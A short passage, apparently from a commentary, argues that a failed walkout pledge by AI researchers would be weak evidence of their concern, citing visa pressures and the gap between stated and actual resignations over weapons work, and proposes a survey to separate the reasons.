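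The author argued that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers were reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. But a failed pledge would be poor evidence of how worried they were. Foreign researchers on H-1B work visas might refuse because they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed, and other people would refuse because they thought a walkout would achieve nothing. Similarly, far more researchers said in 2019 that they would resign or threaten to resign over weapons work than have done so since. The survey stage could help distinguish the reasons by asking people who would not pledge whether they weren't worried enough or had too much to lose.
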